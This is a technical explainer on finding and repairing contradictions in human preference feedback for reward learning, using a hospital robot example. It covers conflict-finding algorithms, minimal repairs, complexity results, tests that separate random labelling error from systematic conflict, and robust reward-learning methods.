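Junker designed QuickXplain not only for speed but also to give users of interactive software what they want, an explanation that contains the constraints they consider most important. It therefore takes a ranking and avoids low-ranked constraints where it can. It reported the trio above because the manager's statement ranked last. If the manager's statement had ranked first and the ward worker's second, it would have reported the pair. An analyst could rank feedback statements by how carefully people made them, because a conflict among the most careful statements is harder to dismiss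 as a slip.

Many applications used QuickXplain before Rodler (2020) published the first proof that it works, in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*. Rodler notes that people often struggle to see why the algorithm is correct. It relies only on the fact that adding statements to an inconsistent set can't make it consistent. This holds for any class of rewards, so QuickXplain and the deletion filter also work for nonlinear rewards, provided there is a reliable way to test consistency.

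### Why slack doesn't name a culprit

Another approach is to let statements bend. The test in the previous section used one shortfall s for all the statements. Suppose each statement instead has its own slack eᵢ ≥ 0, so that it reads

w·dᵢ + eᵢ ≥ 1,

and a linear program finds the weights with the smallest total slack. It's tempting to conclude that the statements with positive slack are the wrong ones.

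The hospital example shows why this fails. Adding c1, c2 and c3 with their slacks gives e₁ + e₂ + e₃ ≥ 3, so the total can't be less than 3. Many different weights reach that total:

| Weights w | Slack on c1 | Slack on c2 | Slack on c3 | Slack on c4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| (2/3, 1/3) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The weights (0.5, 0.5) violate statements from three people, while (1, 1) violate only the ward worker's. The linear program minimises the total amount of violation, regardless of how many statements share it, so the two choices tie and the result depends on the solver.

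If the manager had given no feedback, the slack would be even less informative. The total would still be 3, but the weights (0, 0) would now reach it by giving the other three people a slack of 1 each. The weights (−1, 0) would put all the slack on the operator, (0, −1) on the safety officer and (1, 1) on the ward worker. Any of the three could be the only person at fault, and the total slack would be the same.

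Chinneck and Dravnieks's elastic filter uses slack only to guide the search. It solves the program above, removes the slack from every statement that used some, and repeats this until no reward fits. The statements that have lost their slack must contain a minimal conflict.

Suppose the solver first returns (1, 1). Only c3 uses slack, so the filter now requires c3 to hold without slack. The smallest total slack is then 5, and one way to reach it is w = (0, −1), with a slack of 3 on c2 and 2 on c4. When c2 and c4 must also hold without slack, no reward fits, and the filter returns {c2, c3, c4}. This set contains the pair c3 and c4, which conflict even without c2, the safety officer's statement. c2 used slack because it is part of the trio, but the filter did not return the whole trio. Running the deletion filter on the three statements removes c2.

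The elastic filter is good at finding small conflicts. In every round, at least one member of every conflict needs slack, so the number of rounds can't exceed the size of the smallest conflict. But the result can still depend on how the solver breaks ties. If it had returned (0.5, 0.5) in the first round, c1, c2 and c3 would all have lost their slack in that round, and the filter would have reported all three.

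### From conflicts to repairs

Chinneck describes the usual method as a loop of finding a minimal conflict, fixing it and testing again until the constraints are consistent. Suppose an analyst at the hospital finds the pair {c3, c4} and withdraws the manager's statement. The other three people's statements still conflict, so the analyst must withdraw one of those too. Withdrawing only the ward worker's correction would have resolved all the conflicts in one step, but the analyst couldn't have known this from the pair alone.

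A set of statements is a minimal repair if and only if it contains at least one statement from every minimal conflict and would miss some conflict if any statement were dropped from it. Such a set is called a minimal hitting set. If a repair missed a conflict, all of that conflict's statements would remain after the repair, so the remaining statements would be inconsistent. Conversely, if a set contains a statement from every minimal conflict, removing it leaves a consistent set, since otherwise the deletion filter would find a minimal conflict among the remaining statements.

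For the hospital, c3 hits both conflicts by itself. If c3 stays, c4 must go to break up the pair, and either c1 or c2 must go to break up the trio. That gives three minimal repairs:

| Minimal repair | Statements that remain | A reward that fits them |
|---|---|---|
| {c3} | c1, c2, c4 | (1, 1) |
| {c1, c4} | c2, c3 | (−1, 0) |
| {c2, c4} | c1, c3 | (0, −1) |

Choosing a repair also limits what the reward can be. Keeping the ward worker's correction means rewarding the robot either for dawdling or for approaching people. Here the smallest repair is also the most sensible, but the smallest repair doesn't always remove the feedback that was actually wrong.

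Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns (2023), in *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization*, trace this duality to Reiter's work on faulty machines and to later work by Liffiton and Sakallah. Reiter's diagnoses are minimal repairs, with components in place of statements. His adder has one diagnosis with a single gate and two with a pair of gates, the same pattern as in the hospital example.

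The duality also holds in reverse, so the minimal conflicts are the minimal hitting sets of the repairs. To hit {c3}, {c1, c4} and {c2, c4}, a set must contain c3 and either c4 or both c1 and c2, which gives the pair {c3, c4} and the trio {c1, c2, c3}. In an earlier paper with the same title, Gamba and colleagues (2021) use this to find the conflict with the lowest total weight, where each constraint's weight reflects how hard it is to understand. At each step, their algorithm finds the lowest-weight set that hits every repair found so far. If that set is inconsistent, it is the lowest-weight conflict. If it is consistent, the algorithm can enlarge it while keeping it consistent, and the statements left out form a new repair to hit. With equal weights, the algorithm would always return the pair in the hospital example, whatever the order of the statements.

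### Finding the smallest repair directly

An analyst can also look for repairs without listing any conflicts. *Resolving inconsistencies among constraints on the parameters of an MCDA model* (Mousseau, Figueira and colleagues, 2003) does this for decision analysis, where a person models their own preferences by adding one judgement at a time. A new judgement may contradict the earlier ones. Withdrawing it always restores consistency, since the earlier judgements were consistent without it, but the person may be surer of it than of something they said earlier.

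Their main tool is an integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each statement gets a switch yᵢ, which is 0 if the statement stays and 1 if it goes. For the hospital, the program is

minimise y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄

subject to w·dᵢ + M yᵢ ≥ 1 for every i, with each yᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

M is a large number. When yᵢ is 0, the statement applies as usual. When yᵢ is 1, M makes the left side so large that the statement no longer restricts the weights. Unlike slack, a switch adds the same amount to the objective however badly the statement fails, so the program minimizes the number of statements switched off. It returns y₃ = 1 and zeros elsewhere, which is the repair {c3}.

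To get the next repair, add a constraint that rules out the one just found. If the program has returned a repair S, the new constraint is

sum of yᵢ over the statements in S ≤ (number of statements in S) − 1.

At least one statement in S must then stay, so the program can't return S again, or any larger set that includes it. For S = {c3}, the constraint is y₃ ≤ 0. The program next returns {c1, c4} or {c2, c4}, and after a constraint is added for that set, it returns the other. With all three constraints, the program has no solution, which proves that the list is complete.

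Mousseau and colleagues collect larger repairs as well as the smallest, because a person might rather give up two judgements they consider unimportant than a single important one. In their worked example, the four repairs remove one, two, two and four of the eight constraints.

They also give a method that needs only ordinary linear programs. Suppose the ward worker's correction arrived last and the hospital wants to keep it. Among the rewards that satisfy the other three statements, the best lead the correction can have is −2, at w = (1, 1), where c1 and c2 hold with equality. At least one of those two must therefore be dropped. Without c1, the best lead rises to −1, which is still short of 1, and c4 now limits it. Without c1 and c4, the lead has no upper limit, so {c1, c4} is a repair. Starting with c2 leads to {c2, c4} in the same way.

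*Empathic network learning for multi-expert emergency decision-making under incomplete and inconsistent information* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) applies the integer program to a group of experts, who compare options for responding to an emergency and give some information about how much they influence each other. If no model fits all their statements, the program finds the smallest set to remove. The same kind of added constraint then produces alternative sets, and the experts choose among them.

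Their version gives switches only to what the experts said. Rules that belong to the model itself, such as that the influences on each expert sum to 1, have no switch, so they can't be removed. The choice of which rules get switches affects the result. If the hospital's designers insist that neither weight may be negative and give that rule no switch, the ward worker's correction conflicts with the rule by itself. {c3} is then the only minimal conflict and the only minimal repair, and the alternative repairs that removed the manager's statement are no longer available.

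M must also be chosen carefully. With M = 2, switching off c3 only relaxes it to w₁ + w₂ ≤ 1, while c1 and c2 together still require a sum of at least 2, so the program would wrongly find that no single removal is enough. A very large M avoids this error but causes numerical problems, and Chinneck describes the formulation as slow in practice. *An Efficient Diagnosis Algorithm for Inconsistent Constraint Sets* presents FastDiag (2021), which avoids the integer program. It uses the same divide-and-conquer idea as QuickXplain to find a minimal repair directly from a ranking of the constraints, although that repair need not be the smallest.

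### What the search costs

Finding a minimal conflict takes little computation, but finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, as Sankaran (1993) proved in *A note on resolving infeasibility in linear programs by constraint relaxation*. This means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For a linear reward, the smallest repair consists of the comparisons that the best possible weights get wrong, so finding it is the same as the familiar machine learning problem of finding the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes.

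With two features, the problem is easy. If the weights can be arbitrarily large, only the direction of w matters, so an analyst can turn w through a full circle and count the failures at each angle. Each extra feature means this exhaustive search takes much more computation.

An approximate method can guarantee to keep a large share of the statements and still remove far more than necessary. Amaldi and colleagues note that a method can guarantee to keep at least half as many statements as the best solution. This is easy for comparisons, because for nearly any weights w, either w or −w scores the preferred option higher in at least half of them. Scaling the weights up then gives each of those options a lead of at least 1. But if only 100 out of 10,000 statements need to go, a method that keeps half of them removes 5,000, which is 50 times as many as necessary.

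The same argument shows that any contradictory collection of statements splits into two consistent groups, provided that every comparison has a nonzero difference, because w satisfies some of the statements and −w satisfies all the others. Amaldi and colleagues mention that this holds for all linear systems in which no statement conflicts by itself. Finding that two rewards together fit all the feedback therefore doesn't show that people fall into two camps. The split is informative only if it matches something known independently, such as who made each statement.

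Finding the smallest conflicting set is also hard. Amaldi and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find a conflicting set within a fixed multiple of the smallest size, no matter how large the multiple.

Listing every minimal conflict can be impossible because there are so many. Suppose every outcome has its own score, so that each minimal conflict is a cycle of preferences, and the comparisons form a chain of 20 stages. Two separate routes lead from the start of each stage to its end, with two comparisons on each route. One more comparison places the last outcome above the first. These 81 comparisons contain 2²⁰ cycles, or about a million minimal conflicts. All of them include the final comparison, so withdrawing it removes every conflict. The number of conflicts is therefore a poor measure of how much is wrong with the feedback.

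In practice, programs report conflicts as they find them and stop when time runs out. *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (Bendík, Černá and Beneš, 2018) describes an algorithm that records which sets are already known to be consistent or inconsistent. Every subset of a consistent set is consistent, and every set that contains an inconsistent set is inconsistent, so one test can settle many sets. After finding a conflict, the algorithm looks for the next one inside a smaller set, where each search needs fewer tests.

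Ijima and Yawata (2026), in *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration*, train a neural network that uses the conflicts and repairs found so far to propose which constraints to delete. Ordinary consistency tests then correct the proposal, so a bad guess wastes time but can't produce a false conflict. With the same number of tests, the method found more conflicts than conventional methods did. That would be most useful where each test is slow.

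An analyst who only wants the smallest repair may not need the full list of conflicts. Chinneck describes a method by Parker and Ryan that finds one conflict, computes the smallest set of statements that includes at least one from each conflict found so far, and tests whether removing that set leaves the rest consistent. If it doesn't, the remaining statements contain a new conflict to add to the list. In the hospital example, the method might start with the pair and try removing c4. The trio would still conflict, and the smallest set that includes a statement from each of the two conflicts is {c3}.

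### How many statements can a minimal conflict contain?

For a linear reward with d features and no limits on the weights, a minimal conflict contains at most d + 1 statements. Amaldi and colleagues derive this bound from theorems by Motzkin and Fan. The hospital example has two features, so the limit is three statements and the four-person certificate c1 + c2 + 2c3 + c4 can't be minimal. Subtracting the certificate c3 + c4 from it leaves c1 + c2 + c3, which still cancels without the manager's statement.

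A conflicting set with more than d + 1 statements can always be reduced. For a weighted sum of differences to be zero, it must cancel on each of the d features, which imposes d conditions on the multipliers. Keeping the sum of the multipliers fixed adds one more. If more than d + 1 multipliers are positive, they can be adjusted within these conditions until one reaches zero, and the statement with that multiplier can be dropped.

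The bound doesn't depend on the amount of feedback. With two features, no minimal conflict has more than three statements. Ten thousand statements about forty features may contain an enormous number of minimal conflicts, but each has at most 41 statements, few enough for a person to read through.

The number of minimal conflicts can be very large. A thousand comparisons on two features contain about 166 million groups of three. If the labels came from coin tosses and no two feature differences lay along the same line, each group would have a one in four chance of being a minimal conflict, so the expected number would be about 42 million.

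When every outcome has its own score, the bound grows with the number of outcomes. For example, a cycle of thirty comparisons among thirty outcomes is a minimal conflict of thirty statements. If a developer freezes a language model and trains only a linear reward on its 4,096 internal features, the bound is 4,097 statements, which is too many for anyone to review and may be more than the whole data set contains.

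If training also changes the features, the bound no longer applies, because the reward is no longer linear in the quantities being learned. The consistency test also becomes unreliable. Chinneck points out that if a solver for nonlinear problems finds a solution, the constraints are consistent, but if it fails, their status is unknown. The solver may have started from a bad point or stopped too early. Running the deletion filter on such a model gives what Chinneck calls a minimal intractable subsystem, a set of constraints that this solver could not satisfy with these settings. For a neural reward model, that might be five comparisons that one training run failed to fit but another would fit easily from a different starting point.

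## When is a contradiction only random error?

If each label independently has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, 100 labels are all correct only 0.6 per cent of the time. Not every wrong label causes a contradiction, but thousands of labels will almost certainly include some that do. Treating every label as a strict constraint would then rule out every reward, including the right one. A more useful test is whether the feedback contains more contradictions than ordinary mistakes would produce.

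### Why averaging often works

Suppose 11 people answer the same comparison and each has a 20 per cent chance of getting it wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only about 1.2 per cent of the time. Fitting one reward to many comparisons pools answers in a similar way, because every comparison is used to estimate the same weights.

Random flips also leave the direction of a preference intact. If 90 per cent of people would choose A over B and 20 per cent of the labels then flip, A still gets 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74 per cent of the labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these shares correspond to reward differences of about 2.2 and 1.0, so the flips roughly halve A's lead. A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for this. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) builds flips into the training objective and proves that, with enough data, the method recovers the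 same reward as clean labels would. However, its guarantee for learning the flip rates assumes that the reward model already predicts the clean preferences accurately.

Experiments on language models show the same pattern. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on human comparisons of chatbot answers after randomly swapping some of the labels. Swapping 10 per cent lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The preferred answer's average lead in score shrank much faster. It halved when about 16 per cent of labels were swapped for a small model, and 33 per cent for a larger one. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a score of 0.757 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, when half the training labels were replaced with random ones, and 0.532 when all of them were.

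Real mistakes may not be spread so evenly, since people are more likely to make them when two options are close. Wu also swapped 30 per cent of the labels selectively. Swapping labels on the clearest pairs left most of the signal intact, but swapping them on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. The argument for averaging therefore depends on where the errors fall as well as how many there are.

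### What the average hides

When the Bradley–Terry model is fitted to the hospital feedback, each statement pulls the weights in the direction of its own difference d, with a strength equal to the probability that the model assigns to the opposite answer. At the best fit, these pulls sum to zero.

This is why c1, c2 and c3 alone give the indifferent reward (0, 0), where each pull has strength 0.5. The table shows the pulls at (0.42, 0.42), the best fit once the manager's c4 is included:

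| Statement | Lead under the fit | Probability of the answer given | Strength of pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 (operator) | 0.42 | 60% | 0.40 |
| c2 (safety officer) | 0.42 | 60% | 0.40 |
| c3 (ward worker) | −0.84 | 30% | 0.70 |
| c4 (manager) | 0.84 | 70% | 0.30 |

When each difference is multiplied by its entry in the last column, the results add up to zero, apart from rounding. The column is therefore a certificate of infeasibility, which proves that the statements conflict. The fit produces this proof, but training normally outputs only the weights.

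In principle, finite weights are a sign that the feedback conflicts. If some reward fitted every statement, doubling its weights would always raise the likelihood, so there would be no best fit. In practice, developers penalise large weights or stop training early, so they get finite weights whether or not the feedback conflicts. The finite weights in the two hospital fits therefore don't reveal a conflict.

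Repeating the questions would show that the inferred indifference is false. Suppose the operator, the safety officer and the ward worker each give the same answer ten times. The best fit is still (0, 0), which treats all 30 answers as coin tosses, but the chance of 30 tosses matching those answers is about one in a billion. Indifferent people would have given mixed answers.

### How many cycles should random error produce?

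Take three items whose true order is A, B, C, and let each of the three labels flip independently with probability p. A cycle appears in two cases:

- only the A–C label flips, with probability p(1 − p)²;
- the A–B and B–C labels flip but A–C doesn't, with probability p²(1 − p).

If an annotator strictly ranks three items but reports each pairwise comparison wrongly with independent probability p, the three reported preferences form a cycle with probability p(1 − p). At p = 0.05, 1,000 separate triples should yield about 48 cycles, and the count would usually fall between 34 and 61 by chance alone. Explaining a count of 100 would require a higher error rate or a cause other than random error.

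Most errors cause no cycle. At p = 0.05, about 14 per cent of triples contain at least one wrong label, but only a third of those form a cycle. The others give a consistent but wrong order.

The formula also requires that no two triples share a label. If 30 items are in perfect order and a single label flips, placing the last item above the first, the flip creates 28 cycles, one for each item in between. An analyst whose triples overlap should simulate random flips on the actual set of comparisons instead of using the formula.

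Assuming a single error rate for all pairs is another simplification. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, three items with equal rewards form a cycle 25 per cent of the time. This falls to 13 per cent if neighbouring items are 1 apart in reward, and to 0.4 per cent if they are 3 apart. Cycles will therefore cluster among items with similar rewards even when all the answers come from one reward function, so a fair test has to allow for more errors on those pairs.

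Counting cycles is also a weak test. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, simulated 30 items with ten numerical comparisons per pair and planted two cyclic triples. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the classical cycle count detected the inconsistency only 7.8 per cent of the time, while their own test detected it 81.8 per cent of the time. Their test compares the squared residuals from the best-fitting scores with those expected from noise alone. The cycle count does worse because it uses only the direction of each pair's majority, not its size.

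### Why the error rate must come from repeated questions

If an analyst estimated p from the cycles themselves, random error could explain almost any result, because every cycle rate up to 25 per cent matches some value of p. With 100 cycles in 1,000 triples, for example, p would be about 0.11, but the analyst could not tell from the cycle count whether people really make that many mistakes.

Asking the same person the same question twice gives an independent estimate of the error rate. *Dominance and transitivity* (Birnbaum, 2023) assumes that a person's real preference stays the same within a short session, so if the two answers differ, one of them must be an error. If each answer is wrong with probability e, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e).

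If independent errors at a single rate are the only cause, the share of triples that form a cycle should be exactly half the share of repeated questions whose answer changes. When people change 20 per cent of their answers, 100 cycles in 1,000 triples is the number expected from such errors alone. If they change only 9.5 per cent, these errors leave about 52 of the 100 cycles unexplained.

Birnbaum gives a hypothetical example in which 100 people choose twice between two gambles, one of which is plainly worse. Each time, 25 choose the worse one. If these were all random slips, about 37 people should change their answer, but only 20 do. This implies that people slip about 11 per cent of the time and that about 18 per cent of them systematically prefer the worse gamble. The calculation assumes that people who prefer the better gamble slip as often as people who prefer the worse one. If the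 two rates differ, a single repeated question gives only a range of possible estimates.

In Birnbaum's experiment, 220 people judged each choice four times. After correction for error, violations of transitivity came to about 3 per cent, which Birnbaum concedes a sceptic might dismiss as too small to support a theory. For simple choices between gambles, random error therefore explains most of the apparent violations.

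The repeated question should go to the same person, with other questions in between. If a second person answers it, a changed answer may reflect a different preference, which the analyst would wrongly count as noise. Repeating a question also doesn't reveal mistakes that people make consistently. In an earlier study by Birnbaum, two participants chose the plainly worse gamble 60 times out of 60.

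Singh and Davidov show that when each pair is compared only once, the data can't separate noise from real cyclic preferences. The exception is when the analyst can name a small group of suspect items beforehand and estimate the noise from the rest.

Too few cycles can also be informative. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge who shuffled the items at random and answered from that list would never produce a cycle, but would give different answers on the next run. A judge could also repeat the same cycle on every run. They tested three language models on ranking people for housing support and emergency care, and found that the Llama model had the fewest cycles but the Qwen model gave the most stable rankings.

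### Where the extra conflict falls

If there are more cycles than the error rate predicts, the next step is to check whether they cluster around particular items or annotators. If the errors are random, each item and annotator should appear in cycles about as often as their number of labels and the closeness of the options would predict. Suppose one annotator gave 2 per cent of the labels, spread at random over the triples. Since each cycle contains three labels, that annotator's labels should appear in about 6 per cent of the cycles, or three out of 48. If they appear in 20, the annotator may be careless, have read the instructions differently, or want something different from everyone else.

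In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found that one model's contradictions were concentrated around Denver. They repeatedly asked language models which of two US cities had more people. Their test lets errors depend on how close two items are, but if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. For one DeepSeek model, 5.7 per cent of all triples broke this rule, compared with 13.8 per cent of those containing Denver. The best explanation they found was a mixture of rankings, some of which placed Denver third and another 41st. Denver is 19th, so the model seemed confused about that city in particular.

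An excess of conflict doesn't show that several rankings exist, because errors that are correlated across comparisons could produce the same pattern, as Chawla and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't show that anyone recorded a label wrongly. Singh and Davidov applied their test to nine seasons of professional basketball and in every season rejected the model that gives each team a single strength score. The results were recorded correctly, but some teams may match up well against particular opponents.

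### The largest consistent subset

Economists met the same problem in shopping records. If a household bought one basket of goods when it could have afforded another, it presumably preferred the first, and a consistent household's preferences should never form a cycle. In an early study of 250 households, nearly every one made a few inconsistent choices. A test that almost every household fails isn't very useful, so economists wanted to measure how badly each one failed.

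Houtman and Maks (1985), in *Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference*, proposed finding the fewest purchases to remove so that the rest are consistent. The removed purchases are the smallest minimal repair, and the Houtman–Maks index is the share of purchases that remains. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) gives the example of a score of 0.941, meaning that the largest consistent subset contains 94.1 per cent of the choices. In the hospital example, removing c3 leaves three of the four statements, so the index is 0.75.

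If a true reward exists within the chosen class, the index puts a lower limit on the number of wrong statements. Removing all the wrong statements would leave a consistent set, so there must be at least as many of them as there are statements in the smallest repair. For the hospital, that minimum is one. With a 5 per cent error rate, four statements include at least one mistake 18.5 per cent of the time, so the hospital's contradiction could easily be a slip.

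For larger data sets, the analyst can generate a fitted reward's answers to the same comparisons, randomly flip them at the error rate found from repeated questions, and calculate the index for the result, repeating this many times. If the real index is lower than nearly all the simulated ones, random error is a poor explanation. Each simulation requires an NP-hard search, so the test needs a fast algorithm. *Consistent subsets* (Heufer and Hjertstrand, 2015) notes that the original algorithm is impractical for larger data sets and offers faster ones. Dean and Martin calculate the index in under a second for cases that were previously insoluble, and suggest that it could become a formal statistical test.

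Houtman and Maks's index is computed by removing whole purchases, along with every preference they imply. Feedback should be removed in the same way. The nurse's demonstration gave three constraints, but if the nurse made one mistake, dropping all three should count as one removal. The index ignores severity, so a near tie counts as much as a flagrant contradiction.

### Tolerating false answers without finding them

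A learner can also make use of the largest consistent subset idea without ever working out which statements to remove. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, treat each answer as a cut that removes some candidate rewards, but let a candidate survive a few disagreements. Their rewards are neural networks, and the method repeats four steps:

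1. Sample 16 networks from the rewards that remain.
2. Use them to generate behaviour, and pick ten pairs of runs on which the networks are divided about which run is better.
3. Ask a person to compare each pair. Every candidate reward gets one vote for each answer it agrees with.
4. Keep the candidates with enough votes and discard the rest for good.

A threshold of ten votes out of ten works if all the answers are right, but it would permanently discard the true reward after a single false answer. Xie and colleagues therefore set a conservativeness level γ, the largest share of answers in a batch that might be false. Setting γ = 0.2 lowers the threshold to eight votes, which keeps the true reward as long as no batch contains more than two false answers.

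If c1, c2 and c3 form one batch with a threshold of two votes, the weights (1, 1), (0, −1) and (−1, 0) all survive, and each is inconsistent with a different person's answer. A Bradley–Terry fit would have returned (0, 0), whereas batch cutting keeps three specific explanations that later answers can help distinguish. This advantage could disappear if the robot had to act immediately, because the method controls the robot with the average of the sampled rewards, and the average of these three is also (0, 0).

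If all the feedback formed a single batch, the Houtman–Maks index would be the highest threshold that any reward could meet. Smaller batches let the method learn as it goes and choose informative questions.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots. A program answered the questions using a known reward, and the researchers flipped a fixed share of the answers in each batch. The baseline fitted Bradley–Terry rewards to all the answers. The table shows average performance over five runs, measured by the known reward, for three of the six tasks. The second column shows the robot's performance when given the known reward.

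| Task | Known reward | Method | 0% false | 10% false | 20% false | 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole | 148.6 | Bradley–Terry | 143.3 | 101.4 | 52.3 | 42.8 |
| | | Batch cutting | 137.8 | 137.0 | 130.7 | 111.3 |
| Walk | 472.9 | Bradley–Terry | 444.4 | 421.2 | 401.8 | 277.0 |
| | | Batch cutting | 459.4 | 441.4 | 447.1 | 417.2 |
| Stand up (humanoid) | 210.1 | Bradley–Terry | 107.0 | 85.6 | 84.2 | 69.3 |
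| | | Batch cutting | 134.7 | 148.0 | 117.9 | 106.5 |

With no false answers, the methods performed similarly on the first two tasks, but with 30 per cent false answers, batch cutting did much better on all three. It also did better with false answers on the other tasks, which were turning objects in a robotic hand and making a four-legged robot stand on its back legs. Averaging may not protect against even random errors, because the Bradley–Terry baseline lost nearly two thirds of its score on the pole task at a random error rate of 20 per cent.

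However, the test conditions favoured batch cutting because Xie and colleagues set γ to the actual error rate, which a developer wouldn't normally know. In a separate test on the walking task with 20 per cent false answers, setting γ to 30 per cent made little difference, but setting it to zero hurt performance badly. Guessing too high therefore seems safer, although Xie and colleagues expect a higher γ to require more questions.

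Flipping a fixed share of the answers in each batch also kept every batch within the limit. If each answer were instead false with an independent probability of 20 per cent, a batch of ten would contain more than two false answers 32 per cent of the time. The walking task used 120 batches at that error rate, so the method would almost certainly discard the true reward. Even with γ = 0.5, the true reward would remain after all 120 batches less than half the time. A similar reward might still remain and work well, but the guarantee would no longer apply. Larger batches would help because the share of false answers would vary less between them.

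The method gains robustness but loses information about the feedback. It assumes that one true reward exists, so it counts every answer that disagrees with that reward as false, whether the person slipped, misunderstood the question or wanted something else. If two answers in every ten come from ward staff who care about something the other staff don't, γ = 0.2 allows the method to override those answers in every batch. The final reward doesn't record their objections. A developer could preserve them with little extra work by recording which answers most of the surviving rewards reject, and who gave them.

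## Can the cause be read from the contradiction alone?

Random error is only one reason why feedback may conflict. In the hospital, the ward worker's correction c3 belongs to both minimal conflicts, so an analyst would probably examine it first. Any of these six causes could explain it:

- A wrong label: the software stored the two paths in the wrong order, and the ward worker really preferred the faster path with more clearance.
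- An ambiguous instruction: the hospital asked staff to correct the robot when it was "in the way". The ward worker took this to mean in the way of trolleys, not people.
- A missing feature: the original path crossed a wet floor, which neither speed nor clearance measures.
- A wrong model of how people choose: the ward worker thought the robot was about to turn into a bed. The model assumes that people know where the robot is heading, so it treats the push as a judgement on a path the ward worker never had in mind.
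- A real difference in what people want: the ward worker unloads supplies as the robot passes, which is easier if it is slow and close.
- No settled preference: the ward worker had no view about the two paths and might have pushed the robot the other way on another day.

### Three repairs that fit equally well

Three of these explanations are easy to write as changes to the example. For the missing feature, each difference gets a third number that records whether the preferred run kept off a wet floor when the rejected run didn't. This number is 1 for c3 and 0 for the other statements.

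| Explanation | Change | Weights | Leads for c1, c2, c3, c4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | c3 becomes (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| Missing feature | c3 becomes (−1, −1, 1) | (1, 1, 3) | 1, 1, 1, 2 |
| Real difference | The ward worker gets a separate reward | (1, 1) for the others, (−1, 0) for the ward worker | 1, 1, 1, 2 |

Every lead is at least 1, so all three changes restore consistency, but each would make the robot behave differently. If it faces the same two paths again, the robot crosses the wet floor under the reward from the reversed label and takes the slower, dry path under the reward with the extra feature. With separate rewards, its choice depends on whose reward it uses.

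The extra feature works because its weight affects only c3. The designers can raise that weight until c3 holds, which frees the other two weights just as deleting c3 would. Giving the ward worker a separate reward has the same effect. The analyst can therefore use the minimal repair {c3} to find which comparison to investigate, but not to determine whether its label is wrong, it involves something unmeasured, or the person who gave it wants something else.

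A single minimal conflict is even less informative. Without the manager's statement, reversing any one of c1, c2 and c3 would restore consistency, because any weights that satisfy two of them give the third a negative lead. The conflict proves only that at least one of the three statements, or an assumption they share, is false.

### When is the smallest repair the likeliest?

Removing c3 is the smallest repair, which may suggest that the ward worker is at fault. If each statement independently has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong and all the shared assumptions hold, an error in c3 alone is 19 times as likely as errors in exactly c1 and c4. Under these assumptions, across all combinations of errors that could explain both conflicts, the chance that c3 is wrong is about 92 per cent.

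This calculation depends on the error rates. If the ward worker errs 1 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent, the chance that c3 is wrong falls to about 12 per cent. An analyst who knows these rates can give each switch in the integer program a weight of log((1 − p)/p), where p is that person's error rate. Removing c3 then carries a weight of 4.6, while removing both c1 and c4 carries a weight of only 2.8.

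Errors may also share a cause. If the operator and the manager used the same faulty screen, one fault could have reversed both of their answers. The repair {c1, c4} would then require only one thing to go wrong, just like {c3}.

Errors are not always rare, either. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without being told who had written them. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation for it. Of the 500 items, 37.6 per cent had at least one such error. The researchers had chosen items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so this is probably higher than the rate for ordinary items, but a search for conflicts would also find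 disputed items like these.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) found in the same data that the odds of departing from the consensus label were about nine times as high on ambiguous items. Ambiguity was identified partly from the annotations, which may exaggerate the effect. Still, error rates also varied between annotators and between rounds, so a single error rate for every statement would be a poor assumption.

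Even with the right error rates, the calculation compares only different sets of wrong labels. Suppose forty ward workers independently push the robot off wet floors, and each correction conflicts with the manager's statement, and also with the operator's and safety officer's statements taken together. The smallest repair would remove two of those three statements and keep all forty corrections, leaving a reward for dawdling or for approaching people. The missing feature would explain everything without any wrong labels. Counting removals cannot show whether that explanation is more likely, because its likelihood also depends on how often designers overlook something that matters.

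### Dividing the blame with overlapping judgements

If many people judge the same items, an analyst can begin to tell whether an unusual answer reflects the person or an unclear item. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) describes a method for this called CrowdTruth. In its main application, about 15 people read each medical sentence and choose which relation, such as "treats" or "causes", it expresses between two highlighted terms. Disagreement may come from the sentence, the reader or the definitions of the relations, and CrowdTruth scores each of these separately.

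A sentence's clarity is the number of votes for its most popular relation, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared vote counts. If all readers choose the same relation, the clarity is 1. If eight choose "causes" and six choose "side effect", the clarity is 8/√(64 + 36), or 0.8.

The method first removes the least clear sentences, so that readers aren't penalised for being given unclear ones. It then measures how far each reader's choices differ from everybody else's and whether any other readers tend to agree with them. It labels a reader low quality only if they consistently disagree with the crowd and generally agree with nobody. Aroyo and Welty report that these scores were more than 90 per cent effective at identifying low-quality readers.

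To check the definitions, the method measures how often readers choose the same two relations for the same sentences. For example, when one sentence linked a contrast agent to a disease in patients with kidney failure, some readers chose "causes" and others chose "side effect". The two relations have different formal definitions, but neither experts nor lay readers could tell which relation the sentence expressed, so the disagreement was not the readers' fault.

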